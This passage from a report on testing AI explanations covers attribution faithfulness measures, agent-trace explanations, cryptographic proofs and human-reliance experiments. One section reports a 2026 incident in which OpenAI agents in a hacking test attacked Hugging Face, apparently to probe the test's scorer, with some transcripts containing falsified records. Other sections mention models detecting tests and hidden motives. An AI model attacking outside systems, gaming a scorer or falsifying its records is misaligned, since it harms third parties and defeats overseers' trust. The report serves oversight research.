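Each s is the agent's internal state, each a is an action such as a database search, and each o is the result of that action. Suppose an agent reviewing a loan application looks up the debts of another person with the applicant's name. An attribution for its last step would correctly show that the debts contributed heavily to the decision, but would leave out the faulty search that returned them.

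Designers can make such gaps less likely. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a robot design in which one central component receives all of the system's information, makes the decisions and builds the explanations. Any component that runs separately from it will be hard to explain. The design uses readable logic for its main decisions and restricts neural networks to narrower jobs such as recognising images, so it would be difficult to apply to an agent built around a language model.

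### Accounts written by another model

An agent's log may be too long for a person to read, so a developer may ask a second language model to explain it. The reader then gets that model's interpretation of the log, which leaves out anything the log did not record or the model missed.

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, try to keep the second model close to the evidence. Their method has four steps:

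1. Software converts the log into a standard sequence of actions and observations.
2. The user's goal becomes a list of separate requirements, such as "establish the applicant's debts".
3. At each step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent treats as settled and what evidence supports them. It must point to a place in the log for each claim, and fixed rules reject claims without valid support.
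4. A language model writes the explanation from the resulting report.

If the debt search returned an error and the agent made its recommendation anyway, the report should show that the agent treated the debts as settled without evidence. Human and automated judges rated these explanations as more faithful to the log and more complete than those from a model told only to explain the log.

The method accepts evidence from outside, such as a tool's output, or from the agent's own notes. If the agent wrote down a debt figure that it had made up, the report could class the requirement as "self grounded" and group it with the cases where behaviour matches the evidence. An overseer would have to look for that label to notice the problem. Vineis and colleagues also don't judge whether the agent's final answer is correct, and being faithful to a log is weaker than being faithful to the computation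 that produced the agent's actions. Separate tests are needed to find out whether a model explains its own behaviour better than another model can.

### Behaviour in tests

Developers also use a system's behaviour in tests to explain how it will behave in deployment. A test may leave out filters, real users and real consequences, and the model may detect that it is being tested. An overseer can compare which safeguards and tools are active in the two settings, and check records of ordinary use for behaviour similar to that seen in the test.

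In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to try to infer the agents' motives from records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

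The investigators based this reading on about 1,300 transcripts of the actual runs, which included the agents' reasoning traces, and on messages the agents had sent each other. Although this evidence came from the events they were trying to explain, they describe their answers as preliminary. They could not question the main model involved, and some records were missing. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse much of the material, and it sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol gave a misleading account.

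The result is also limited evidence about deployed systems. The main model was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters for the test. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not investigate this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs caused such behaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

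### Tying an explanation to the system in use

The simplest safeguard is to attach a version identifier to both the decision and the explanation, so that anyone can see whether the identifiers match. People can easily forget to update a name such as "credit model 4.2". A hash is safer because it is a short string computed from a file by software, and it changes whenever the file does. It needs to cover the threshold, rules, written instructions and document collection as well as the model. A lender that rents a language model over the internet may be unable to compute a hash for it, and has to trust that the provider hasn't changed the model while keeping its name. The applicant has to trust the lender that the identifier is accurate.

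Logs provide more detail. For each decision, the lender can store the exact input, the retrieved documents and tool results, the versions and settings in use, and the output before and after any filter. This takes storage and means holding more personal data. Long logs are also expensive to analyse. In one investigation, METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Logs can also be incomplete or false. At least 96 of the transcripts in that investigation contained falsified records of agents' actions. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An agent's log is more trustworthy if the agent cannot write to it.

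With a good log and an archived copy of the system, an outside examiner can rerun the decision. If the output matches the original, the examiner can recompute the explanation and compare it with the one the lender gave. For a modest model, this takes little computing time. Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit cases with SHAP, or just under ten seconds a case, so five reruns of one disputed case would take less than a minute.

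A rerun may not match the original exactly, because different hardware and software can produce slightly different results even from the same seed. Reruns are impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model. For example, OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated the main model from the incident and closed it to researchers.

Cryptography can replace some of the trust that these methods require. ExpProof is meant for a lender that might use one model for decisions and a more innocent one for explanations. It works as follows:

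1. Before any applications arrive, the lender publishes a commitment to its model. This is a string that reveals nothing about the model's weights but can't be matched to different weights later. The settings for LIME are also fixed in advance.
2. The applicant submits her data and a random number. The software combines it with a number the lender has already committed to, and uses the result to choose the points that LIME samples, so the lender can't pick convenient ones.
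3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the explanation came from the committed model and the agreed procedure without revealing the weights.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof.

This method works for a single applicant, whereas a search for inconsistencies requires many people's explanations. Yadav and colleagues report that a proof for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, on a server with 64 processors. BorderLIME took nearly five minutes. But they tested only neural networks with two layers of 16 units each (fewer than 1,000 weights) and forests of five or six decision trees, while language models have billions of weights.

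A valid proof shows only that the lender followed the procedure. LIME may still describe the model badly, and the lender could have trained the model to make biased decisions while producing harmless-looking explanations. Detecting that would require a separate proof of how the lender trained it. The proof also covers only the committed model, so if the bankruptcy rule runs afterwards, the applicant can receive a valid proof about a score that did not decide her case.

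## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

A version identifier or a cryptographic proof can show that a lender computed an explanation from the right model, but not that the explanation is faithful. Testing faithfulness is hard because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare the explanation with. Researchers instead work out what should happen if the explanation is true, and check whether it does. For example, the model's score should fall when they remove the input that the explanation ranks first.

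### Removing the inputs ranked highest

If an attribution correctly ranks debts as the main reason for a refusal, removing the debts from the file should change the output more than removing anything else. DeYoung and colleagues turned this idea into two measures, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out as follows:

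comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Here x is the full input, R is the parts of it that the explanation marks as important, and s is the model's score for the output it gave. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that the score fell a lot when R was removed. Confusingly, low sufficiency is also good, because it means that R alone kept the score near its original level.

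With images, researchers usually remove pixels gradually. In the Deletion test, they replace pixels in order, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and record how fast the model's score falls. In the Insertion test, they start from an empty image and add pixels in the same order. The score should rise quickly if the explanation is accurate.

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so "removing" a pixel means replacing it with another value, such as black, an average colour or random noise. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on one image classifier and found that their ranking on the Deletion test depended heavily on the replacement. They also proved that the problem arises in linear models, where Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients get the best possible score if the test replaces inputs with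 zeros, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad do if it adds random noise.

A test of explanations can favour the method that makes the same comparison as the test. Suppose a score is 2 × income + 3 × savings, and an applicant has an income of 6 and savings of 1. Setting income to zero lowers the score by 12, and setting savings to zero lowers it by 3, so a test that uses zeros favours methods that rank income first, as Gradient × Input does. If the test instead changes each input by the same small amount, savings move the score more, which favours the plain gradient.

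Replacing inputs can also create cases unlike any the model saw in training, such as a photograph with black holes in it or an application with a large mortgage and no income. Hooker and colleagues objected that when performance drops on such inputs, a tester can't tell whether the model lost information it relied on or the input was just too unlike its training data. Picard and colleagues measured both effects and found that the replacements that removed the most information also produced the least natural images. With most replacements, the classifier confidently predicted a class even when the image consisted entirely of the replacement.

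Insertion produced much more stable rankings across 11 replacements, but that may not make it the better test. About 80% of a method's Insertion score came from very unnatural images, so methods may score well mostly by quickly bringing the classifier back to something familiar. Picard and colleagues propose computing a replacement image for each model, designed to leave the features in the model's second-to-last layer at zero, which improves the trade-off.

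Retraining also addresses the objection about unnatural inputs. Hooker and colleagues' procedure, ROAR, removes the highest-ranked inputs from the data and trains a new model on what remains, so the model is tested on the same kind of altered inputs it was trained on. If the new model performs much worse than the original, the removed inputs mattered.

However, retraining produces a different model from the one the explanation describes. It shows whether a model can do without an input, but not whether the original model used it. The earlier model, for example, used x₁ and ignored x₂, an exact copy of x₁. An explanation that names x₁ is correct, but it would fail the test because a model retrained without x₁ would learn to use x₂ and lose no accuracy.

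When a test removes words from the input, a language model may fill the gap from general knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that an unchanged answer can still count as evidence against an explanation that named the removed words. But the model might have used those words when they were there. The model may also refuse to answer because the altered text looks unnatural.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a removal test needs a control. If rerunning the same prompts changes 4 answers out of 100, and removing words from them changes 6, that is weak evidence that the removed words mattered.

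### Randomising the model

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if someone destroys what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps on this principle in 2018. They randomised a classifier's weights step by step, and separately trained models on random labels, which left nothing real to learn about the classes. The tests showed that some methods produced heatmaps that depended mainly on the image and hardly on the model.

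Passing this test is weak evidence for a method. Software that returned random numbers would pass, because its output would change every time. Failing is more serious, but a tester still has to check why the heatmap stayed the same. For example, Gradient × Input gives a black pixel zero contribution whatever the model's weights are, so part of its heatmap will always follow the outline of the image.

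*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops the comparison into a statistical test that works for many kinds of explanation:

1. Choose a measure T of how well an explanation fits. For an attribution, T could be the correlation between the contributions and the actual effects of altering the inputs.
2. Run the explanation method on the real model and calculate T.
3. Make B randomised versions of the model, run the same method on each and calculate T again.
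4. Calculate p = (1 + the number of randomised versions with a T at least as high) / (B + 1).

A low p means randomised copies of the model rarely do as well as the real one. Suppose a lender's staff train a probe that reads applicants' postcodes from the model's activations with 81% accuracy. If probes on 3 of 20 randomised copies do at least as well, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, which is poor evidence that the model learned to represent postcodes. If none do, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% limit. The test is valid with any number of copies, but with fewer than 19, p can't get as low as 5%.

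Randomising all the weights is only one possible comparison, and each kind can rule out a different alternative:

| What the tester changes | Alternative that the comparison can rule out |
|---|---|
| All the weights | An untrained network would give the same result |
| The weights in one block of layers | The result doesn't depend on what that block learned |
| The labels used to train a probe | The probe could have fitted any labels equally well |
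| The directions in which activations point, by a random rotation | Arbitrary mixtures of components would look as meaningful as the individual ones |
| The stage of training, by using an earlier version | The result was already there before the later training |

Rotating the activations or randomising one block requires no retraining, so testers can use either comparison on large models. But a low p-value supports only the claim T measures, so in the postcode example the model might still ignore postcodes when it scores applicants.

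### Models with a planted reason

Removal and randomisation tests do not check explanations against a known right answer. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), most measures of attribution quality therefore give only a rough idea of how methods compare with each other, not of how good any of them is. The paper proposes borrowing unit tests from software engineering, where a programmer checks one small piece of behaviour against a known right answer.

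A tester can create an answer key by writing the model's formula by hand, as in the loan example, or by training a network on invented data with a known rule, as Koenen and Wright did. A developer can also train a hidden objective into a language model, like the one that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agent had to find in Claude Haiku 3.5.

When a tester plants a reason in the training data, she must confirm that the model uses it. Suppose she stamps a small mark on every training photograph of a dog. The network may learn to recognise the mark, the dogs or both, so a heatmap that doesn't highlight the mark isn't necessarily wrong. She can check whether the network uses the mark by adding it to photographs of cats and seeing if the network labels them as dogs.

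Even a known formula doesn't always determine the right attribution. A unit test that requires zero attribution for unused inputs would pass interventional Shapley values but fail conditional ones. If an unused input is an exact copy of a used one, conditional Shapley values give it credit because it carries the same information.

Tests with planted reasons are better at exposing bad explanation methods than at confirming good ones. If a method misses the only reason in a tiny model, it probably can't be trusted with a large one. But a method that finds a simple planted reason may still miss one that nobody planted, especially if the model combines many inputs.

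### Changing an input and looking for a mention

Self-explanations need a different test because they are prose and don't rank inputs that a tester could remove. Instead, a tester can insert something into the prompt, as in the experiments with hints, and check whether the explanation mentions it. Siegel and colleagues introduced a measure that counts all the insertions, whether or not they changed the decision. Cheah and colleagues based their training reward on this measure.

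The measure is the correlation between influence (whether the change altered the decision) and mention (whether the explanation refers to the change). Suppose a tester makes 100 changes to loan applications and gets these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered the decision | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Did not alter it | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

For a table with two rows and two columns, the correlation is

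(12 × 64 − 8 × 16) / √(20 × 80 × 28 × 72) = 640 / 1,796 ≈ 0.36

A score of 1 would mean that the model mentioned exactly the changes that altered its decision, and 0 would mean that whether it mentioned a change was unrelated to whether the change altered its decision. If the tester had counted only the 20 influential changes, the model would have scored 60%, and it could have reached 100% by mentioning every change. Under the correlation, a model that mentions every change or none of them scores zero.

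The score also depends on how many of the changes are influential. Suppose the model's explanations still mention 60% of the influential changes and 20% of the others, but there are now 50 of each. The correlation rises to 0.41, even though those rates haven't changed. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the proportion of influential changes is similar. Cheah and colleagues used equal numbers of both kinds in their datasets so that a model couldn't get a high reward in training by never mentioning the changes.

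Deciding what counts as a mention is difficult. Cheah and colleagues searched for the inserted word and its grammatical variants, and acknowledge that this misses synonyms and paraphrases. The search could also count a denial as a disclosure, because "The word 'secretly' did not affect my answer" contains the inserted word.

The yes-or-no measure of influence is also crude, because it ignores changes that don't alter the decision. A change that raises the probability of refusal from 51% to 95% counts as having no influence if the lender would have refused the applicant anyway. Siegel and colleagues have also used a graded measure, which compares whether the explanation mentions a change with how far that change moved the model's probabilities.

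The test's most important limit is that it covers only what the tester inserts. A model's explanations could mention every planted opinion and still omit the influence of an applicant's postcode, which was in the file from the start.

### Predicting the model's answers to similar cases

Hints and planted opinions also become less useful as models improve, because newer models are less likely to fall for them. If a hint almost never changes the answer, testers have few cases in which to check for disclosure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem. They propose testing simulatability instead, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. The test has four steps:

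1. A language model answers a question about one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case, usually a real record from the same dataset that differs in one or two details.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first model's answer to the original one. It predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
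4. The researchers give the new case to the first model and check both predictions.

The simplest result is the difference between the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. But a predictor that is already 95% accurate can gain at most five points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

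If a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them, the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed a net 30% of its errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction with explanations, 0 means no benefit, and a negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

### What 18 models' explanations revealed

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets were tables of records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, incomes and a bank's marketing. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Every question had two possible answers, and the researchers averaged the results of five predictors.

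Every model's explanations improved the predictions overall, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 36.5% after normalising. The table's last column gives the share of cases where all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
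| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Larger models did not always do better. The gain rose with size among the Qwen models, but Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest score. The proprietary models showed no clear trend. More reasoning before the answer made little difference.

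Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78%, compared with 36% with explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Most of the shortfall in both models therefore had causes other than inconsistency.

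The average normalised gain varied widely by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative gains, with Gemma 3 12B at −30%. Reading these models' explanations made things worse on the dilemmas, which the overall averages don't show.

One dilemma shows how an explanation can mislead. A car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men, although a reader who believed the principle would have expected it to continue straight again.

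The last column of the table covers explanations that Mayne and colleagues call "highly misleading", but an explanation can qualify even if no predictor was right before reading it. Some cases may have been hard to predict anyway, or the model may have answered the second question inconsistently.

In the income data, such errors were more likely when cases differed in education, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. The researchers suggest that models mostly struggle to describe how they use relevant details, rather than hiding social bias. There were exceptions. In one income case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not mention race or marital status, but its prediction changed when those details did.

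For the Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues also compared explanations with reasoning traces. The explanations consistently helped the predictors more, perhaps because the traces were more than five times as long and the relevant parts were harder to find. A safety team that reads the trace because it seems closer to the computation may therefore be worse at predicting the model's behavior than one that reads the explanation.

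### Do the models know something about themselves?

A self-explanation might help a predictor simply because it is a sensible argument for the answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with an explanation written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models from each family.

Self-explanations led to better predictions than substitute explanations in all five model families, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. The advantage in normalised gain was smallest for Gemma 3 (1.7 percentage points) and largest for GPT-5 (4.3). The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Access to their own reasoning traces may explain part of the advantage, but the Gemma models produce no such traces and still had an advantage.

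The advantage of self-explanations is small compared with the total gain. For GPT-5, self-explanations gave a gain of 35.9% and other models' explanations gave 31.7%, or nearly nine-tenths as much. The proportion was higher in the other families. Some of this shared benefit may still reflect how the model decides, because two models that agree on a case may have similar reasons. But a high normalised gain doesn't by itself show that a model has reported on its own computation.

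The explanations also made the predictors less likely to expect a different answer when the model gave the same answer twice. The predictors made this mistake 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Mayne and colleagues count this in the explanations' favour, but a confident argument for the original answer could have a similar effect even if it did not contain the real reason.

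### What the predictive test leaves out

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour and still give the wrong reason. Suppose a lender's model refuses people because of their postcode, but the explanation given is high debt. If people in that postcode usually have high debts, the explanation will predict most refusals correctly. Testing on real records keeps the cases realistic but preserves such correlations, so it can't separate two details that always change together. A tester would have to construct an applicant with the same debts and a different postcode, even if few such people exist.

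The predictors were AI models, and stronger ones gained less from the explanations. GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points and Qwen 3 32B's by 12, partly because GPT-5 mini was already more accurate without explanations. A person such as a loan officer might find a different part of the explanation useful, or misread it in ways that a language model wouldn't.

The main results also come from short descriptions of tabular records with yes-or-no answers. When Mayne and colleagues tried the method on questions about social stereotypes written in ordinary prose, the normalised gain was much smaller, at 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. They consider the test for free-form writing an open problem.

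The models also had no obvious incentive to mislead. The researchers do not know whether explanations would remain as useful if a model were trying to hide its reasoning, and they occasionally saw signs that a model recognised it was being tested. They also warn that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. A model could explain thousands of routine decisions well and still conceal its reason for a critical one.

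### Why the tests disagree

Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular measures of faithfulness correlate only weakly, so the method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks near the bottom on another, as Sarpong and Commey report. Some researchers have concluded that such measures are too unreliable for practical use. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that many of the disagreements are legitimate because "accurately represents the model" does not specify what the explanation claims.

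Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk that an applicant will default. The estimate starts at 10%. The model adds 50 points if either the credit file or the court register shows a bankruptcy, and 30 points if the applicant's income is low. An applicant with both bankruptcy entries and a low income gets an estimate of 90%. One explanation for this estimate is the entry in the credit file, and another is the low income.

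| Reason named | Risk with only this input | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Risk without this input | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit file entry | 60% | 30 points | 90% | 0 points |
| Low income | 40% | 50 points | 60% | 30 points |

Both measurements are correct, but they rank the two inputs differently. The credit file entry scores higher than the low income on sufficiency, because on its own it produces more of the risk. It scores lower on comprehensiveness, because removing it changes nothing while the court register still shows the bankruptcy.

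A single measure can also reverse its own ranking. Explanation infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed for attributions, compares the change that the contributions predict with the change that occurs:

infidelity = E[ (predicted change − actual change)² ]

Here E is the average over the changes the tester chooses to make, and lower is better. One attribution for the applicant gives 25 points to each bankruptcy entry and 30 to income, which are the Shapley values when the reference is someone with none of the three. Another gives nothing to either entry and 30 to income. If the tester removes one input at a time, the second attribution predicts every result exactly, while the first is wrong by 25 points for each entry. If the tester removes both entries together, the risk falls by 50 points, which only the first attribution predicts.

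Shanklin and colleagues break such tests down into three choices: which inputs to compare with the original case, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Most tests average the results, which can favour an explanation that is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong.

Some disagreements between measures come from measuring badly rather than from asking different questions. The choice between sufficiency and comprehensiveness depends on what someone wants to know, but a score that reflects how well a heatmap helps a classifier cope with strange images doesn't answer a question anyone has. Shanklin and colleagues also distinguish choosing what to measure from measuring it badly. Sarpong and Commey advise reporting several measures, which helps reveal a disagreement, but someone still has to work out which kind it is.

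### Which test answers an overseer's question

An outside auditor who checks an American refusal notice needs to test the reasons it lists. The notice gives no numerical contributions, so infidelity would test numbers that the applicant never received. Comprehensiveness is better suited to testing whether the decision depended on the listed reasons, and sufficiency to testing whether those reasons alone would have led to the refusal.

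Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that an American bank proposed for choosing the reasons in these notices. It compares lists of a fixed length and picks the one whose reasons have the highest average contribution, measured with a form of Shapley values. They conclude that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open. If the notice in the example above had room for only one reason, such a procedure would choose low income, at 30 points, because the 50 points for the bankruptcy are split between two entries. The auditor would need to test the two entries together to see that the bankruptcy contributed more.

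A developer's safety staff may need different tests for different decisions. Before relying on a probe or a heatmap, they can randomise the model to check whether the result depends on what it learned. To test whether a language model discloses a particular kind of influence, such as a user's opinion, they can add that influence to the prompt and measure how its effect on the model's answers correlates with the model's mentions of it. They can use the normalised gain for the broader question of whether reading the model's explanations makes its next decisions easier to predict. None of these tests can rule out a rare hidden motive that the test cases never trigger.

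A loan officer usually has to judge a single explanation, and an average over thousands of other cases can't show whether that one is true. If her software lets her edit the file, she can test a specific claim. If the explanation given for a refusal is the applicant's debts, she can lower them, leave everything else alone, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the debts weren't necessary for the refusal, though they could still be one of two reasons that were each enough to cause it.

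## Testing whether explanations help people oversee AI

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still not help a loan officer spot which refusals to overturn. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without it, and they rarely do. Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched more than 18,000 papers and found that fewer than 1% of explainable AI papers validated explainability with humans (*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, 2025). They searched by keyword, so they may have missed some studies, but probably not enough to change the overall finding.

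### The standard experiment

In the usual experiment, people judge cases for which the researchers know the right answer. Some judge alone, some see the AI's answer, and some see the answer with an explanation. Researchers measure the effect of the explanation by comparing the last two groups, since both see the AI's answer.

Researchers deliberately include wrong AI outputs in these tests and score them separately. They measure how often people follow the AI's correct outputs and how often they reject its wrong ones. Following a wrong output is called overreliance. Some experiments also record people's confidence. For example, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) measures how well people's confidence matches their accuracy.

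How often people agree with an AI overstates how much they rely on it, because they would often have reached the same answer alone. In many experiments, researchers therefore ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. The researchers can then count how often participants who were initially wrong switched to a correct AI answer, and how often those who were initially right kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

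How to score an explanation depends on its purpose. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) lists five purposes, including getting people to accept a system and revealing its faulty reasoning. An explanation that made people agree with everything the system said would score very well on acceptance but be useless for revealing errors.

### How higher accuracy can hide worse oversight

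Suppose an AI system recommends approving or refusing 100 loan applications and is right about 80 of them. These invented numbers show how reviewers do with and without explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong outputs followed | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| AI errors caught | 8 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 80 |

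The explanations raise accuracy by four percentage points, but reviewers catch half as many errors. Accuracy rises because right outputs are four times as common as wrong ones, so following the AI more often tends to produce more correct decisions. A reviewer who accepted every output unread would also make 80 correct decisions but would catch no errors.

Whether the explanations are worth having depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Without them, reviewers override 12 right outputs and accept 12 wrong ones. With them, they override 4 and accept 16. If accepting a wrong output costs c times as much as overriding a right one, the total costs are

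without explanations: 12 + 12c

with explanations: 4 + 16c

The explanations reduce the total only if c is less than 2. For a developer's safety staff, a missed dangerous output could be far worse than an unnecessary check, so they would be better off without the explanations.

### An experiment with a fictional language model

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional language model, before giving their own. The researchers prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity and made half of them wrong. Each response included an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The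 explanations gave facts supporting the answer and did not claim to describe how a model had reached it.

| Theta's response | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations, participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6, and overall accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7%. When Theta was wrong, participants were also more confident with an explanation (5.47 out of 7) than without one (4.92).

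Sources improved both rates. Whether to add an explanation to them depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and sources alone gave the highest accuracy, 52.6%, compared with 51.5% for sources and an explanation together. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been 74.2% with both and 69.2% with sources alone. But people would still have caught more of Theta's errors with sources alone.

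Only 119 of the 308 participants opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they had not, though those who did may already have been more careful. The sources were all real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant ones could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the answer about Brazil was yes, but the explanation gave the country's population as 213 million, about half of South America's 430 million. Participants followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. This suggests that people notice some errors in explanations, but the evidence is limited because the contradictions arose by chance in only three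 questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Chest X-rays

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each assessed 80 chest X-rays. All had some training in reading X-rays, but they were not specialist radiologists. For each image, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a short written explanation and 20 with both.

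Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but this result hid a difference in the cases where the AI was wrong. In those cases, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only the text than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both.

Participants nevertheless liked the text best and the heatmaps least. They thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although Kayser and colleagues had set both systems to the same accuracy. A hospital that asked its doctors to choose between the two would have picked the text, even though it made errors harder to catch.

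Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. An explanation can describe an X-ray accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. When wrong suggestions came with written explanations that the radiologists had rated relatively highly, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. Explanations were most useful when right suggestions had accurate explanations and wrong ones had poor explanations. A developer can't simply arrange this, because it would have to know which suggestions were wrong.

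Each person took part only once, and Kayser and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully reproduce clinical working conditions. A doctor who used the same system for months might learn when to distrust its written explanations, or might stop reading them.

### Wrong explanations of correct advice

Conversely, a bad explanation of a good output can lead reviewers to reject it. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) asked 136 people to identify birds in photographs, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and an explanation. One group's explanations were sentences describing the bird, and the other's were the three photographs the system rated most similar. Everyone judged 12 birds, three for each combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong explanation.

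A sentence counted as wrong if it contained a factual error about the species the AI had named. A set of photographs counted as wrong if it included at least two birds of other species. These labels don't measure faithfulness, since the system may really have found those birds the most similar.

A short test divided the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. When the AI was right and a non-expert had started out wrong, mismatched photographs made the non-expert 26 percentage points less likely to accept the correction than matching photographs did. For wrong sentences, the difference was only 3 points. Non-experts may notice a photograph of another species more easily than a false detail about a wing.

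The same cue helped experts when the AI was wrong. Experts who had first identified the bird correctly kept their answer 57% of the time when the photographs were mismatched, but only 29% of the time when the explanation was coherent, with all three photographs showing the AI's wrong species.

In this experiment, the quality of the explanation was unrelated to whether the answer was right, because each combination of good or bad explanation and right or wrong answer was equally common. Treating a bad explanation as a warning would have misled people as often as it helped them. A bad explanation is a more useful warning if the system tends to explain its errors badly, as the one in the X-ray experiment did. Before deploying a system, an organisation could compare its explanations of right and wrong outputs, and then tell reviewers whether a bad explanation is a good reason to doubt the answer.

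Spitzer and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answers without explanations, so their experiment can't show whether explanations are better than none. They also count results as significant at p < 0.1, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. The looser threshold matters mainly for some of their findings about people who prefer words or pictures, because the effects of wrong explanations also meet the usual one.

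### A claim that its authors weakened

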